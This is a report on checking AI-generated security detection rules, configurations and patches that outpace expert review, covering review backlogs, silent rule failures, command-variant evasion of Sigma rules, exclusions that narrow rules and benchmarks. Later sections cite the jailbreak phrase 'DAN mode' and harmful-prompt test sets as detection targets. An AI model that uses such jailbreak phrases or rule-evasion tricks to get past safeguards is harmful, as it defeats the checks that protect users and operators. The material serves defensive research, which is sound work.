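# Verifying AI-generated security rules, configurations and code when output exceeds human review

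## Why generated security output outruns expert review

Organisations defend their computer systems with a large body of security artifacts, which are short rules, configurations, patches and pieces of code meant to detect, block or remove threats. Examples include rules for which events should raise an alarm, firewall settings for which connections to admit, and patches that repair flaws in programs. Security engineers used to write all of these by hand, and in careful teams a second engineer read each one before it went into use. Large language models now write them too, much faster than an expert can read, so organisations need a way to tell whether their artifacts work when nobody has time to look at most of them. Tests, formal proofs, AI reviewers, random samples and monitoring after release can partly substitute for reading.

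### What it means for an artifact to be correct

A detection rule is a machine-readable pattern that raises an alert when it matches a log event, file, email or network request. Take CVE-2023-26256, a flaw in an add-on for the project-tracking program Jira. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public register that gives each known flaw a number.) An attacker who puts the sequence `../../` into a web request can climb out of the folder that the add-on is supposed to serve and read other files on the server. Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*, describe a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that writes detection rules, and its rule for this flaw comes down to two conditions:

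```
path equals /plugins/servlet/snjFooterNavigationConfig
AND query string contains ../../
```

The rule is correct if it matches every request that exploits the flaw and no others. Nobody can list those requests in advance, so the rule's correctness depends on an open-ended range of traffic, most of which has not happened yet.

A configuration is a group of settings that decide what a system permits. Two lines of a firewall configuration might read:

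```
allow  tcp  from 10.0.0.0/8  to port 22
deny   tcp  from anywhere    to port 22
```

Suppose a firewall has two rules for port 22, which administrators use to log in remotely. The first allows connections from 10.0.0.0/8, a range of private addresses inside the organisation, and the second blocks all connections. The firewall applies the first rule that matches, so internal staff can connect and outsiders cannot. Swapping the rules would block everyone, while widening the range to 0.0.0.0/0 would let anyone on the internet try to log in. Both altered versions load without an error message. A configuration is correct when it allows the access somebody intended, and often nobody has written down what that is.

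Patches change existing code. The AI company Anthropic (2026) lists CVE-2026-6772 among the flaws its Claude models found: NSS, the library that Firefox uses for encrypted connections, reserved room for 22 optional fields where 23 could occur, and the extra one overwrote neighbouring memory. The smallest conceivable patch (not necessarily the one that shipped) changes one number:

```
- SSL_MAX_EXTENSIONS = 22
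+ SSL_MAX_EXTENSIONS = 23
```

A correct patch removes the flaw without changing the rest of the program's behaviour. This patch would remove the flaw for now, but the flaw would return when somebody adds a twenty-fourth field. A careful reader might notice this problem, but a test that replays the original attack would not reveal it.

### Counting the errors

When a detection rule flags a harmless event, that is a false positive. When it fails to flag a malicious one, that is a false negative. Suppose a rule examines a little over a million web requests, with these invented results:

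| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 1,000 (false positives) | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 999,000 (true negatives) | 999,010 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad, here 90 of 1,090, or about 8%. Recall is the share of truly bad items that the rule flags, here 90 of 100. So the rule catches nine attacks in ten and disturbs only one harmless request in a thousand, and still eleven of every twelve alerts are false. The cause is the base rate, meaning the share of all items that are malicious, which in this traffic is about one in 10,000. With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of harmless items that the rule flags:

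precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A rule's precision depends on how common attacks are in the traffic it checks, so a precision figure means little without that base rate. With 10,000 attacks among the same million harmless requests, the same rule has a precision of 90%. On a test set in which half the requests are attacks, its precision would be 99.9%.

Which error matters more depends on what the artifact does. Garg and colleagues put precision first because a false positive in their system would mark an ordinary user as an attacker. People also tend to notice false positives, since they waste an analyst's time or lock out a customer. The ten missed attacks in the table raise no alert, and outside an invented example nobody would know how many there were. The same terms apply to review, where rejecting a sound artifact is a false positive and passing a faulty one is a false negative.

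### The reading arithmetic

An expert who spends 20 minutes on each rule and works six hours a day reviews 18 rules a day. If a system writes 500 rules a day, the expert reviews 3.6% of them. By the end of a five-day week, 2,410 rules are waiting, which would take the same expert another 134 working days to review, and the following week adds as many again. If one rule in twenty is faulty, the system writes 25 faulty rules a day and the expert reviews about one.

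Reading every rule would take 28 experts who did nothing else. A large company could perhaps hire that many, but they would only keep up with today's output. If k reviewers each read μ rules a day and a system writes λ, they read a share kμ/λ of the output. When λ exceeds kμ, the backlog grows by λ − kμ rules a day. Output can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. Security experts take years to train, and their employers also want them for investigations and for the rules that models write badly. Output depends mostly on computing time, which an operator can double in an afternoon, and the company would then need 56 experts.

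Reading faster does not solve the problem either. One person who wanted to finish 500 rules in a six-hour day would have 43 seconds for each, roughly enough to see that a rule is well formed. Such haste also invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The figure of twenty minutes per rule is itself an assumption, and some work takes longer. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, researchers reviewing a single report of a software flaw have to reproduce the problem, rate its severity, find out whether a fix already exists, and write enough detail for somebody else to repair the code.

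A team can always keep output within its review capacity by generating less. At AWS, Garg and colleagues limited how many vulnerabilities went into their rule generator to avoid overwhelming the engineers who did the final review. The engineers' review capacity therefore limited how much the generator produced.

### Backlogs in the field

According to the same AWS paper, the US National Vulnerability Database published over 48,000 new flaws in 2025, and the high-severity ones alone were more than 15 times as many as one internal team could write rules for by hand. The number grew in 2026, reaching 93,450 published CVEs by 9 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

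AI models now find some of these flaws themselves, and Anthropic's programme for doing so provides the best public record of a review backlog. Reports of flaws are not security artifacts, but they need the same scarce reviewers, and each valid one calls for a patch that somebody must also check. Anthropic scans open-source software with its models, has outside security firms examine some of the results, and reports flaws privately to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws on 8 October 2026 and had manually reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 candidates, of which the outside firms had reviewed 6,376. The reviewed share had fallen from about a fifth to about a sixth in under four weeks. Anthropic calls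 human triage the rate-limiting step.

A second queue forms as reported flaws wait for maintainers to patch them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures Openwall (2026) copied from the company's page. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch also rose, from 1,499 to 4,458. If anything, these figures understate that growth, because Anthropic had removed many duplicates from its totals by November, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

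VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, judges the record much more harshly. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. The gap between 217 and 629 probably arises because Anthropic reveals an entry's details only when its disclosure window closes, so a repaired flaw can remain listed as reported for some time. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's count against Anthropic's numbers, concluded that some of the criticism holds and some rests on an interpretation the numbers do not support. It also noted that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even using the higher count of 629, about seven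 in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

Anthropic has dealt with part of its own backlog by passing findings on unread. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Some projects ask for this: Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that enrol. The labour of checking then falls on the maintainers. VulnCheck looked at 34 such reports published by curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and left nine undecided. Six out of 25 decided cases is a precision of 24%, against the 94.2% that Anthropic gives for findings its outside firms reviewed. (Anthropic labels that figure a "true positive rate", a term which in statistics usually means recall.)

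Both numbers may be accurate. In Anthropic's percentage, a flaw counts as real if an outside firm confirms it, even if the maintainer already knew of it or does not intend to fix it. Curl's code has also been heavily inspected, so few serious flaws presumably remain, and that low base rate would reduce the precision of any search method. Thirty-four reports from one project are also weak evidence about the whole programme.

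The time allowed for this work is also shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Other models will increasingly find the same flaws that one model can find, so a flaw can no longer be expected to stay secret for 90 days. Anthropic says it will continue to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project a large batch of reports. eWeek reported that some maintainers had already asked it to slow down.

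### Fault rates and unread changes

Unreviewed output would matter less if nearly all of it were sound. The longest-running test of this comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws in code. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, found that 56% of generated code samples passed the company's security tests. In October, Veracode (2026) reported a higher average of 62%, with the two best models at 73%.

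Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, breaks down Veracode's October average by type of flaw. Eighteen models wrote code in four programming languages from prompts that did not mention security, and Veracode checked the results for four kinds of flaw. The pass rate was 87.4% for weak cryptography and 83.7% for SQL injection, where an attacker's text runs as a database command, but only 18% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. None of these three rates had moved more than three points since July, so most of the improvement came from the fourth kind, log injection (slipping forged entries into a log). Vonk adds that Veracode did not say how many tasks each category contained, which makes small shifts hard to interpret. The 38% overall failure rate also does not carry over to detection rules or patches,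 because the models were given ordinary programming tasks, and a model told to fix a security flaw could do better or worse.

The broadest figures on review time and unreviewed changes also come from a vendor, Faros AI, which sells into the same market. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports the company's data on 22,000 developers, tracked as their teams went from low to high use of AI. The median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code) merged without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani does not give the starting level, so the share of code merged without review cannot be calculated from that increase.

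Salesforce, the business-software company, has published a smaller account of its own operations. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati report that code volume rose by about 30%, that pull requests regularly passed 20 files and 1,000 lines, and that reviews took longer to come back each quarter. Yet the time reviewers spent on the largest changes levelled off or even fell. They took this to mean that reviewers had stopped engaging with those changes. If so, a company can require a person to approve every change and still lose most of the scrutiny that rule was meant to ensure, without any drop in the number of approvals.

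In an essay on what he calls AI asymmetry, Monperrus concludes from such cases that one should "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He would have AI do the reviewing as well as the writing. Osmani also uses AI reviewers but objects to relying on them alone, because models from the same family tend to share blind spots and can confidently agree on the same mistake. Monperrus is right that human reviewers can't match the volume of AI output, but whether his remedy works depends on how often the AI reviewer misses the AI writer's mistakes, which can't be determined by comparing volumes.

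Scalable oversight is the research term for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check, either because it is too hard or because there is too much of it. With generated security artifacts, the problem is mostly quantity. An expert could judge most individual rules well enough in twenty minutes each, but could not review 500 of them by the next day.

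## How a detection rule can miss attacks without anyone noticing

An organisation that releases detection rules without reading them relies on daily use to expose the bad ones. This often works for false positives, because an analyst who keeps getting alerts about a harmless backup program will complain to whoever maintains the rule. But nobody complains about a silent false negative, which is a missed attack that leaves no trace in the figures people watch. If a rule has raised no alerts for a month, the alert count can't show whether nobody tried the attack or somebody did and the rule missed it.

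Surveys of security staff can only capture the errors that staff know about. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives remained the leading operational burden, but respondents could hardly have ranked attacks they never learned of.

The edit history of public rules gives firmer evidence. Most organisations collect their logs in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which runs detection rules over them, and they rarely publish those rules. However, volunteers from many organisations maintain a public collection of about 3,100 rules in Sigma, an open format that software converts into each SIEM's own query language. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced nine years of edits to this collection and used the language model GPT-5 to classify the purpose of 7,958 changes to the rules'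 logic. Maintainers widened coverage in 41% of the changes and cut false positives in 30%, so they do not neglect missed attacks. But when two consecutive edits to a rule both cut false positives, the median time between them was 32 days, compared with 125 days when both widened coverage. In a second collection, published by the SIEM maker Splunk, the medians were 110 and 187 days. Long and Evans think that false alarms surface within days or weeks and prompt quick repairs, while wider coverage has to wait until somebody discovers a new threat.

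### Rules that cannot match

A log rule names a field and the value to look for. The SIEM checks each event for that field, and if the field is missing, the rule doesn't match. The SIEM usually reports no error, because most events lack most fields. One outdated field name can therefore stop a rule from ever matching.

Long and Evans describe a Sigma rule that guards Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Defender keeps a list of files and folders that it does not scan, and an intruder can hide malware by adding it to the list. The rule raises an alert when the list grows, and in one version it comes down to two conditions:

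```
event ID equals 5007
AND NewValue contains \Microsoft\Windows Defender\Exclusions
```

Earlier versions called the second field `New Value` and then `New_Value`. The right name depends on how the SIEM labels the field when it stores the event. If the SIEM uses a different name and nobody has mapped the two, the rule loads normally but matches nothing.

A rule can name the wrong log source as well as the wrong field. An even earlier version of the same rule read a different log, in which Microsoft's monitoring tool Sysmon records changes to the Windows registry. An organisation that collected Sysmon's events but not Defender's would have lost this detection when it installed the newer version.

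Some faults are simple editing mistakes. In July 2024, someone editing a Splunk rule for new AWS access keys left a stray word between two conditions. Splunk treats a stray word in a search as another condition, so until the next edit removed the word, the rule matched only events that also contained it.

CardinalOps estimated in 2025 that an average of 13% of an organisation's detection rules could never fire, because of problems such as misconfigured data sources and missing log fields, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports that the data came from more than 13,000 rules in hundreds of working SIEMs. A year earlier the figure was over 18%, according to Security Boulevard's *We Love What's Broken … Yes, This Of Course Means SIEM!* (2024).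 CardinalOps sells software for auditing detection rules, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and the organisations it studied may not be typical.

Missing data probably explains more of these dead rules than bad drafting does. Picus, a vendor that tests defences with simulated attacks, linked 50% of the rule failures it saw in 2025 to log collection, according to The Hacker News' *Why SIEM Rules Fail and How to Fix Them* (2025). An expert could study the Defender rule for twenty minutes and find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in what the organisation collects. A model that writes rules from threat reports would miss the fault too, unless somebody gives it the organisation's field names and log sources. Safely simulating the attack would expose the fault, as would searching the live system for rules whose data never arrives.

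Dead rules also distort the measure that many teams use to track their defences. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and teams count how many of those techniques their rules address. CardinalOps found that organisations had rules for 21% of the catalogue on average, although their logs held enough data to cover over 90%. A team could use a generator to fill that gap quickly, but if it only counted rules, its coverage would appear to rise even when none of the new ones could fire.

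### Rules that fit a single example

A rule can work as written and still be too narrow, catching the attack its author saw but few others of the same kind. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for catching malicious email written by ADÉ, an AI agent at the security company Sublime, with rules written by the company's own experts. The researchers removed one human-written rule at a time from the agent's reference material, gave the agent one malicious email that the missing rule would have caught, and asked it to write a rule. They then ran both rules over about 45,000 emails that Sublime had received for analysis during 14 days, using human labels to identify which of the flagged emails were malicious. They did this for 18 rules and published results for 11.

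Their score for each rule is

score = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FP) + U / (TP + FP) ]

TP is the number of malicious emails the rule flags (true positives), and FP is the number of harmless emails it flags. U is the number of malicious emails that this rule flags and none of Sublime's other rules do. The first fraction is ordinary precision, and the second is higher for a rule that catches more of what the other rules miss.

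| Type of email | Malicious emails caught, human rule | Malicious emails caught, AI rule | Score, human rule | Score, AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone scam in a PDF | 756 | 31 | 0.982 | 0.871 |
| Script in an image inside an attached email | 276 | 239 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Harmful file hidden in a web page | 14 | 4 | 0.813 | 0.625 |
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 35 | 0.754 | 0.557 |
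| Coinbase impersonation | 33 | 116 | 0.914 | 0.723 |
| Fake voicemail | 304 | 6 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
| Phishing through a Microsoft form | 57 | 56 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
| Piano giveaway scam | 99 | 38 | 0.780 | 0.737 |
| Fake photo share | 231 | 202 | 0.913 | 0.963 |
| Explicit Google Group invitation | 10 | 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lookalike domain | 8 | 6 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Total or mean | 3,345 | 740 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

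The agent's mean score is close to the experts', but its rules caught 740 malicious emails, while the human rules caught 3,345. These totals add up each rule's catches, so an email caught by two rules counts twice. One human rule, for business fraud, accounts for almost half of the human total. Without that rule and the agent's counterpart, the human rules still caught far more, 1,788 to 705.

The fake voicemail rules show how the score can hide missed attacks. Of the 344 emails the human rule flagged, 304 were malicious (0.884) and 264 were malicious emails that no other rule caught (0.767). The score is the average of these two fractions, 0.826. The AI rule flagged six emails, of which all six were malicious (1) and five were caught by no other rule (0.833). It scored higher, at 0.917, although it missed at least 298 of the malicious emails that the human rule caught.

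The formula doesn't count the malicious emails that a rule misses. If a rule caught a fiftieth as many malicious emails, and its false positives and unique catches fell in proportion, its score would stay the same. A rule that flags only one email scores a perfect 1 if that email is malicious and nothing else catches it. In five of the 11 comparisons, the AI rule scored higher but caught fewer malicious emails. The reverse happened with Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange. The AI rule caught 116 malicious emails and the human rule caught 33, but the AI rule scored lower because it also flagged 16 harmless emails and because Sublime's other rules already caught 41 of the 116. A team that puts precision first, as AWS does with its own rule generator, would tend to prefer the narrower rules here.

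Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat apples to oranges", because the agent had to respond to a single email, while the experts had a large collection of data and wrote their rules with a whole pattern of behaviour in mind. The results therefore do not show that a model would write narrower rules than an expert who had the same evidence. The agent's task does reflect a natural way to use such a tool, since a security team often has one fresh example of an attack and wants a rule for it the same day.

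The paper also explains why the score leaves out false negatives. In practice, nobody knows how many malicious emails have got past every rule; in the paper's words, "we don't know what we don't know". In this experiment, nobody had told the agent which emails its rule should catch besides the one it was given, so there was no agreed list against which to count misses. Sublime's rules also seldom trigger any action by themselves, and pass suspicious emails on to a model or an analyst for further examination.

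Both reasons are fair, but comparing two rules can still reveal some of the misses. All six emails flagged by the AI rule for fake voicemails were malicious, and its weakness is visible only because the human rule caught 304. Similarly, the AI rule for Coinbase shows that the human rule missed at least 83 malicious emails, although some may have been attacks of another kind that the human rule was never meant to catch. The comparison can't reveal malicious emails that both rules missed.

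A rule can become too narrow when it copies conditions from the example it was based on. Bertiger and colleagues show two rules for detecting script hidden in an image file within an attached email. The human-written rule looks for such an attachment and any one of a long list of suspicious code fragments. The agent's rule looks for similar fragments but also requires the attachment to contain the recipient's email address. Each additional required condition reduces the set of emails a rule can match, and this one makes the rule miss attacks that don't include the recipient's address in the attachment.

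The agent's working method may also make its rules narrower. After drafting a rule, ADÉ checks that it catches the original email and then uses it to search past emails, and other AI agents comment on the true and false positives. Adding a condition that removes false positives improves these results, but the search doesn't show whether the condition also excludes malicious emails that nobody has labelled. Bertiger and colleagues attribute the narrowness to starting from a single email and do not test whether the feedback adds to it.

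### Attacks in another form

An attacker can often get the same result with a slightly different command. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2024) measured how often such variants evade rules written by people. They took all 292 Sigma rules that, in February 2021, covered programs starting on Windows, the most common kind of rule in the Sigma collection. For each rule, they tried to run the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine and confirm that the rule matched. They then looked for a command that did exactly the same thing without matching the rule, and checked that it triggered no additional Sigma rule.

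The researchers fully evaded 110 of the rules (38%). Another 19 (7%) listed alternative signs of an attack, and the researchers could evade only some of them. They suspected that 51 more were evadable but could not confirm it, either because they lacked the software the rule was about (mostly malware) or because a conclusive analysis would have taken too much work. Twelve rules were broken and did not detect what they were meant to. The researchers found no way to evade the remaining 100, about a third of the total.

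All the evasions were of five simple kinds:

- inserting characters that the program ignores
- substituting an equivalent symbol or option name
- leaving out characters that the program does not need
- changing the order of the options
- writing a value in a different notation

These evasions work because the rule compares text, and many different texts can make the computer do the same thing. Uetz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to repair the rules by covering every variation. The rule's author cannot foresee them all, and a pattern broad enough to include them could become too complex to run on every event. An attacker who habitually types the long form of an option could evade a rule written for the short form without knowing that the rule exists. If the rules are public, a careful attacker can also test an attack on a private machine and adjust it until no rule fires.

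The same researchers built a system that looks for evasions by comparing each new event with both the existing rules and known harmless activity. They tested it on four weeks of events from a network with more than 50,000 users, and on 512 evasions they had written by hand. It raised no false alerts and detected 70% of the evasions, but the other 30% would have triggered no alert.

These results make it less reassuring to hear that an AI-written rule is as good as a human one. Bertiger and colleagues treat Sublime's human rules as a high-quality baseline, and for email they may be. But a generator could have matched the human-written Sigma rules that Uetz and colleagues studied and still produced rules that small changes to an attack would defeat 44% of the time. That figure comes from one type of Windows rule in an old version of the collection, so it does not apply to email or to today's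 Sigma rules.

Bertiger and colleagues tried to estimate how easily an attacker could get round each email rule. Their brittleness score runs from 0 to 100, where higher means more brittle. It rises when a rule relies on exact matches to things attackers can easily change, such as web domains and internet addresses, and falls when the rule uses signs that are harder to fake, such as a sender's reputation. The AI rules average 69.1 and the human rules 68.8. The fake voicemail rule that caught six emails is rated slightly less brittle than the one that caught 304. The score depends only on a rule's wording. Nobody ran altered attacks against the rules to see which still matched, though the paper lists such tests as future work.

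### Changes after release

A detection rule that worked when it was released can stop working even if nobody changes it. If a software update renames a field the rule checks, or an administrator turns off a log it needs to save storage space, the rule has nothing to match. Because it produced alerts before, people may wrongly take the lack of new ones to mean that there are no attacks.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* describes simulated attacks in which security controls blocked the LockBit ransomware in 30% of runs in 2026, down from 45% the year before. The article lists configuration drift, in which settings gradually move away from what somebody intended, as one reason that controls degrade. But the LockBit figures measure blocking rather than detection, and they do not show how much of the drop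 came from drift.

Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026), in *Credible Threat Detection?*, studied how people contribute to Sigma and found that maintainers continually revise its rules, especially to reduce false positives that users report. They usually do this by adding an exclusion, a clause that stops the rule from raising an alert in a particular circumstance. For example, one Sigma rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks, including those that run Windows Defender. Defender upgrades delete and recreate these tasks, so every upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded all deletions by machine accounts, which Windows uses for its own work. This stopped the false alerts, but it also meant the rule would miss an intruder who used such an account to delete the tasks.

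Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, counted these edits across the same nine years of Sigma's history. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 edits and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The counts are approximate because the program used to find the edits matched a human reader's judgment on about 83% of those it flagged, and it missed some kinds of narrowing entirely. The median rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion, so a reviewer checking it at release would have examined a wider rule than the one people later ran.

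Maintainers remove few exclusions after the first year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this is because people usually re-examine a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops the rule from firing in the situation that would have led someone to reconsider the exclusion. This explanation fits the data, but they have not tested it. One of their results supports it. Maintainers kept exclusions just as long on rules that were the collection's only cover for an attack technique as on rules for techniques that other rules also covered. If they had been weighing the consequences, they would presumably have revisited the first group sooner.

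Virkud and colleagues add that community revisions to rules from commercial vendors can make evasion easier. They describe this as anecdotal, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study of 5,336 file names and paths mentioned in exclusions gives a better idea of the scale. It found that an ordinary program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of them just by choosing its own file name. Another 33% would require permission to write to a protected folder. Because the rules are public, an attacker can look up which names to use, although neither study shows that anyone has.

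Sigma's users inherit these exclusions, often without reading them. One rule detects programs that load a component for managing Windows backup copies, as ransomware often does just before it encrypts a disk. In October 2022, an exclusion was added for everything in the Program Files folder. A comment in the rule says users should replace the folder with the specific applications they know need the exclusion. The folder was still excluded three and a half years later, and the exclusion applies in full for anyone who installed the rule without making that change.

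Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose that experts, instead of rereading every exclusion, start with those that cover many files and that an unprivileged program could satisfy. These make up 657 of the 5,336 file names and paths. Another 984 name one specific file in a protected place, and reviewers could skip those. A program can sort exclusions this way from the text of the rules, but someone who knows the organisation still has to judge whether the excluded activity is harmless there.

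## Testing generated detection rules against attacks and normal traffic

A team can sort exclusions by their wording to decide where to look, but it has to run a rule to find out whether the rule works. A program can run five kinds of check on a generated rule before an expert reads it.

| Check | What a pass proves | A fault that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The rule parses | It follows the grammar of the rule language | It looks for the wrong thing |
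| It converts to the SIEM's query language | A converter can write a query from it | The query never matches |
| It fires on the attack its author had in mind | It can match at least one attack | It matches only that example |
| It fires on attacks its author had not seen | It covers some variation | It misses kinds of attack that the test left out |
| It stays quiet on normal traffic | It raises few false alerts on that traffic | It never matches anything |

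Checks on a generated detection rule range from whether it parses to whether it detects unseen attacks, and each demands more than the one before. Running the rule on normal traffic measures false alarms, but an absence of alerts there is a good sign only if the same rule has also fired on an attack.

### Parsing and conversion

A parser reports an error when a rule breaks the grammar of its language. Good generators easily produce rules that parse and convert without error. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, which writes Sigma rules from published reports on attackers. When it used large hosted language models, every rule it wrote for five reports on the hacking group APT41 converted without error.

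A valid rule can still fire on activity it was not meant to catch. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) asked several models for a rule to catch intruders who use the program curl to read local files through addresses that begin with `file:///`. One model's rule required both the program name `curl.exe` and the text `file:///`. Another model's rule required only `file:///`, so it would also fire when any other program opened a local file that way. Both rules got full marks for syntax and field choice, but an AI judge gave the stricter rule 10 out of 10 for selectivity and the looser one 4.

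Their averages show the same gap. Rules from Meta's Llama 4 scored 9.1 out of 10 on syntax and 7.0 on detection logic, while a compact model that Davaslioglu and Kompella had trained on Sigma rules scored 8.2 and 8.0. An AI judge scored the logic without running the rules on logs. The logic averages exclude answers the judge could not score, which may raise the average of a model that often writes broken rules.

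Conversion can also break a rule without producing an error. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) used fixed templates, not a language model, to turn simulated attack results into 17 Sigma rules. All 17 parsed and converted for two SIEMs. Some searched for phrases such as "DAN mode", which people type to try to bypass a chatbot's safety restrictions. The templates put `\b` on either side of the phrase to mark the edge of a word, and the converter copied it into the query. Maiorano ran the rules in OpenSearch, whose search engine does not support `\b`, so the query returned nothing, even for a prompt that contained "DAN mode".

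Maiorano removed the symbols after conversion. This fixed three rules for chatbot prompts but left eight rules for web attacks unable to match anything, and a team that stopped testing at conversion would have released them.

### Emulated attacks

A tester can check whether a rule fires by carrying out the attack on a dedicated machine and running the rule on the resulting logs. Cai, Qiu and colleagues did this in *From Texts to Rules* for SIGMERGE, a system that extracts attackers' commands from threat reports and writes Sigma rules to detect them. They took ten reports of real intrusions, re-ran the commands in Windows 10 virtual machines and sent the logs to a SIEM. All ten rules were valid, and eight detected their attack. One of the other two had conditions that were too strict. The other could not be tested because its attack depended on the original environment and would not run in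 the virtual machine.

AutoSigma has had no comparable test. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues measured how closely the rules' wording resembled the reports, and how many of the reports' ATT&CK techniques and indicators (such as server addresses and file names) appeared in the rules. Rules from the hosted models included about 95% of the indicators. These measures show that a rule is about the same attack as the report, but not that it would detect the attack. A rule that copies a server's address from the report scores well even though the attacker can move to a new server the next day. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues say that a valid rule should also detect at least one malicious event, but the tool they used to measure validity only checks whether the rule can be converted.

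In *RulePilot*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared their generated rules with human-written ones by text similarity and also ran them in a live Splunk system. In the best result, the rules flagged every suspicious log entry and no others. They still recommend a human check before release, because the models had trouble with field names and with combining conditions.

The log used to test a rule has to come from the attack, not from the rule itself. In one trial, Maiorano built each log line from the first keyword of the rule being tested, and all 15 rules fired. As Maiorano points out, this only confirmed that the test program worked. A generator that writes both a rule and its test attacks risks a milder form of this circularity, because an error about how the attack works will appear in both.

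The largest of these tests on emulated attacks is *CTI-REALM*, a benchmark from Microsoft. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) took attacks from 37 public reports and rule collections and carried them out on Linux machines, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and on Azure's service for Kubernetes, which manages programs running in containers. They kept one to three days of logs from each source, with ordinary activity mixed in. An AI agent gets a description of what to detect, searches the reports and logs, and submits a Sigma rule and a query that runs on the logs. The main version has 50 tasks: 25 on Linux, 17 on Kubernetes and 8 in the cloud.

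The score for a task runs from 0 to 1. Up to 0.35 rewards the work along the way: finding the right report (0.125), naming the right ATT&CK techniques (0.075), looking in the right logs (0.10) and running at least two successful queries (0.05). The other 0.65 is for detection and combines an F1 score for the query with a grade for the Sigma rule. F1 merges precision P and recall R into one number:

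F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Chakraborty and colleagues describe computing precision, recall and F1 "across all returned rows". In one task, a returned log entry counts as correct if it shows a command shell starting one of three clipboard programs. An attack event that the query missed is not among the returned rows, so it is unclear whether misses lower the score. If they do, a narrow rule should get a low F1 even when its precision is high. For example, a query with perfect precision that found only a tenth of the attack events would have an F1 of 0.18.

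The model GPT-5-Mini grades the Sigma rule by reading it, and nobody runs the rule. Syntax counts for a quarter of the grade, and how precisely the rule fits its objective counts for the rest. Security researchers at Microsoft checked a sample of these grades and agreed with them. The agent also develops its query on the same logs that Chakraborty and colleagues then use to score it, so a high score shows that a model can detect an attack in logs it has already worked with, but not that its rule would detect a future attack.

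The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 overall and earned 0.372 of the 0.65 points available for detection. The models averaged 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on Kubernetes and 0.282 in the cloud, where every task involved several steps spread over different logs. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

The points for intermediate steps also make another of the benchmark's results harder to interpret. When Chakraborty and colleagues took the threat reports away from five models, overall scores fell by 0.077 to 0.150, but without reports, no model could earn the 0.125 points for finding the right one. The detection part of the score, measured on its own scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.01 to 0.07.

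### Attacks the author had not seen

Maiorano's first templates matched stock phrases like "DAN mode". Maiorano tested them on fresh material, using 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots. The rules matched none of them, because AdvBench requests are in plain words. The second version of the templates added terms such as "identity theft" and patterns that pair a verb like "write" with something harmful. In a simple test program, the new rules matched 30 of the 50 prompts.

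In OpenSearch, the same rules matched 15 (30%). Part of the drop occurred because OpenSearch was case-sensitive and the test program was not. The rules matched 7 of 50 prompts (14%) from a second collection, HarmBench.

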